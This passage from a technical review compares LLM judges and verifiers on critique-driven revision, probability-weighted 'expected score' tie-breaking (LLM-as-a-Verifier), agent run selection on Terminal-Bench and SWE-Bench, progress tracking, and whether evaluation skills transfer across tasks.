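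Six of the judges could write critiques for the generator to use in revising its answers; Skywork-Critic could not. Revised answers sometimes beat the default and sometimes beat reranking, but with none of the six judges did they meaningfully beat both on any dataset. For the generator that revised most, the version chosen at the end was most often the original. Zhou and colleagues read over 100 revisions and found that the critiques put too much weight on style. Judges sometimes praised a wrong answer for being easy to follow, or raised trivial complaints about a right answer, which could lead the generator to make it wrong.

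Themis was the worst of the ten judges at reranking but had the highest revision score. The revision score is measured relative to each judge's own reranking, so a better reranker has a higher baseline. The result therefore doesn't show that poor judges write better critiques.

Critiques can still help, despite this failure. These judges had learned to give verdicts with explanations, but their training didn't test whether anyone could use the explanations. The CTRL critic, whose reward depended on successful revisions, more than doubled its generator's pass rate on hard programming problems.

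### Scores between the whole numbers

The JETTS judges were much worse at reranking when they rated each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs. They often gave several answers the same top score, and some gave it to all ten. Kwok and colleagues address these ties in LLM-as-a-Verifier without training the model. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Ordinary judging keeps only the most likely one, while LLM-as-a-Verifier takes the average of all of them, weighted by probability:

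R = (1 / CK) × Σ p(v) × φ(v)

Here v is a score token, p(v) is its probability and φ(v) is its numerical value. The sum runs over all score tokens, C criteria and K repeated evaluations. The table gives an invented example with one criterion and one evaluation.

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.3 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.5 |
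| Run B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 + 1.2 + 2.5 = 4.3 |

An ordinary judge would call this a tie. The expected score puts A ahead, because the model was slightly more confident in it.

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench, where coding agents carry out long tasks at a command line. Ordinary judging produced ties in 27% of comparisons between runs, while the expected score produced none. Accuracy at ranking a successful run above a failed one rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when the calculation used 20 score tokens instead of one. The higher figure appears to include 16 repeated evaluations, since a single evaluation reached 74.7%. Scoring three criteria separately and averaging the scores gave 78.3%.

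Breaking ties also creates errors. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. Only one of two runs checked its new query against the real database. The researchers compared the two runs 100 times.

| Scoring method | Right run ahead | Tie | Wrong run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
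| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge was never wrong when it picked a run. If its ties were broken by coin flip, it would pick the right run about 56 times, so the expected score is still clearly better for a system that has to choose one. But a person who would rather be told that two runs are too close to call loses that option unless the system also reports how small the difference is.

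The method chooses among many runs by first comparing each run with two others, then comparing every run with the few leaders. With 20 runs and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and five GPT-5.5 runs per task, it raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Picking a successful run whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, it chose among runs by three different models and reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

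The same score can track an unfinished run. Kwok and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the order of an agent's steps and the scores after each step, where 1 means the score always rises. The correlation averaged 0.848 for successful runs and 0.769 for failed ones. Because scores tended to rise in failed runs too, this evidence is too weak to support their description of the score as a calibrated estimate of progress. Rank correlation also ignores how far a score rises, so a score that barely rises can get the same correlation as one that rises steeply.

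Adding the score to the usual reward for right answers let a Qwen3-8B generator reach the same math accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps, partly because the score can still rank the answers in a group when all of them are wrong. The gain was larger on a robotics task, where the score cut the number of training steps by a factor of about 1.8.

### Does skill in one job carry over?

The most closely related jobs are choosing among finished answers (reranking) and guiding a search. In JETTS, judges' results on the two were highly correlated, and Zhou and colleagues suggest using reranking as a substitute for the search test because it takes less compute. But reranking results can order the judges correctly and still fail to reveal a better kind of evaluator, as the small PRM's lead shows.

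Skill at giving verdicts can carry over to locating errors, but TIPS suggests that this depends on written reasoning and on how closely the steps are connected to the outcome. Without written reasoning, an evaluator that is better at one can be worse at the other. For example, in the Qwen team's comparison of step labels, the PRM that was best at choosing answers was much worse at locating errors than the one trained on human labels.

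Evaluators that do well at other tasks are least likely to also do well at writing useful critiques. The judges that chose answers well in JETTS didn't write critiques that improved them, and the summarisation models of 2022 showed a similar gap between judging and critiquing. LLM-as-a-Verifier recovers some of the information missing from a model's single score, but its output is also a number. A program can use that number to choose between runs, but a person still has to read the losing run to find out what is wrong with it.

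These conclusions come from tests that are hard to compare. ProcessBench doesn't grade the text of a critique, and JETTS used only one PRM and judges from 2025 or earlier. Even similar measures can have different zero points. LLM-as-a-Verifier measured improvement from the average run, so a random choice would score zero, while in JETTS it scores −0.193. LLM-as-a-Verifier's score of 0.38 on Terminal-Bench (3.4 of a possible 9 points of improvement) is about twice the best reranking score in JETTS, but the two can't be compared directly. The generators and tasks were different too. None of the four studies had the same models locate errors, choose answers, guide a search and write critiques for the same set of problems.
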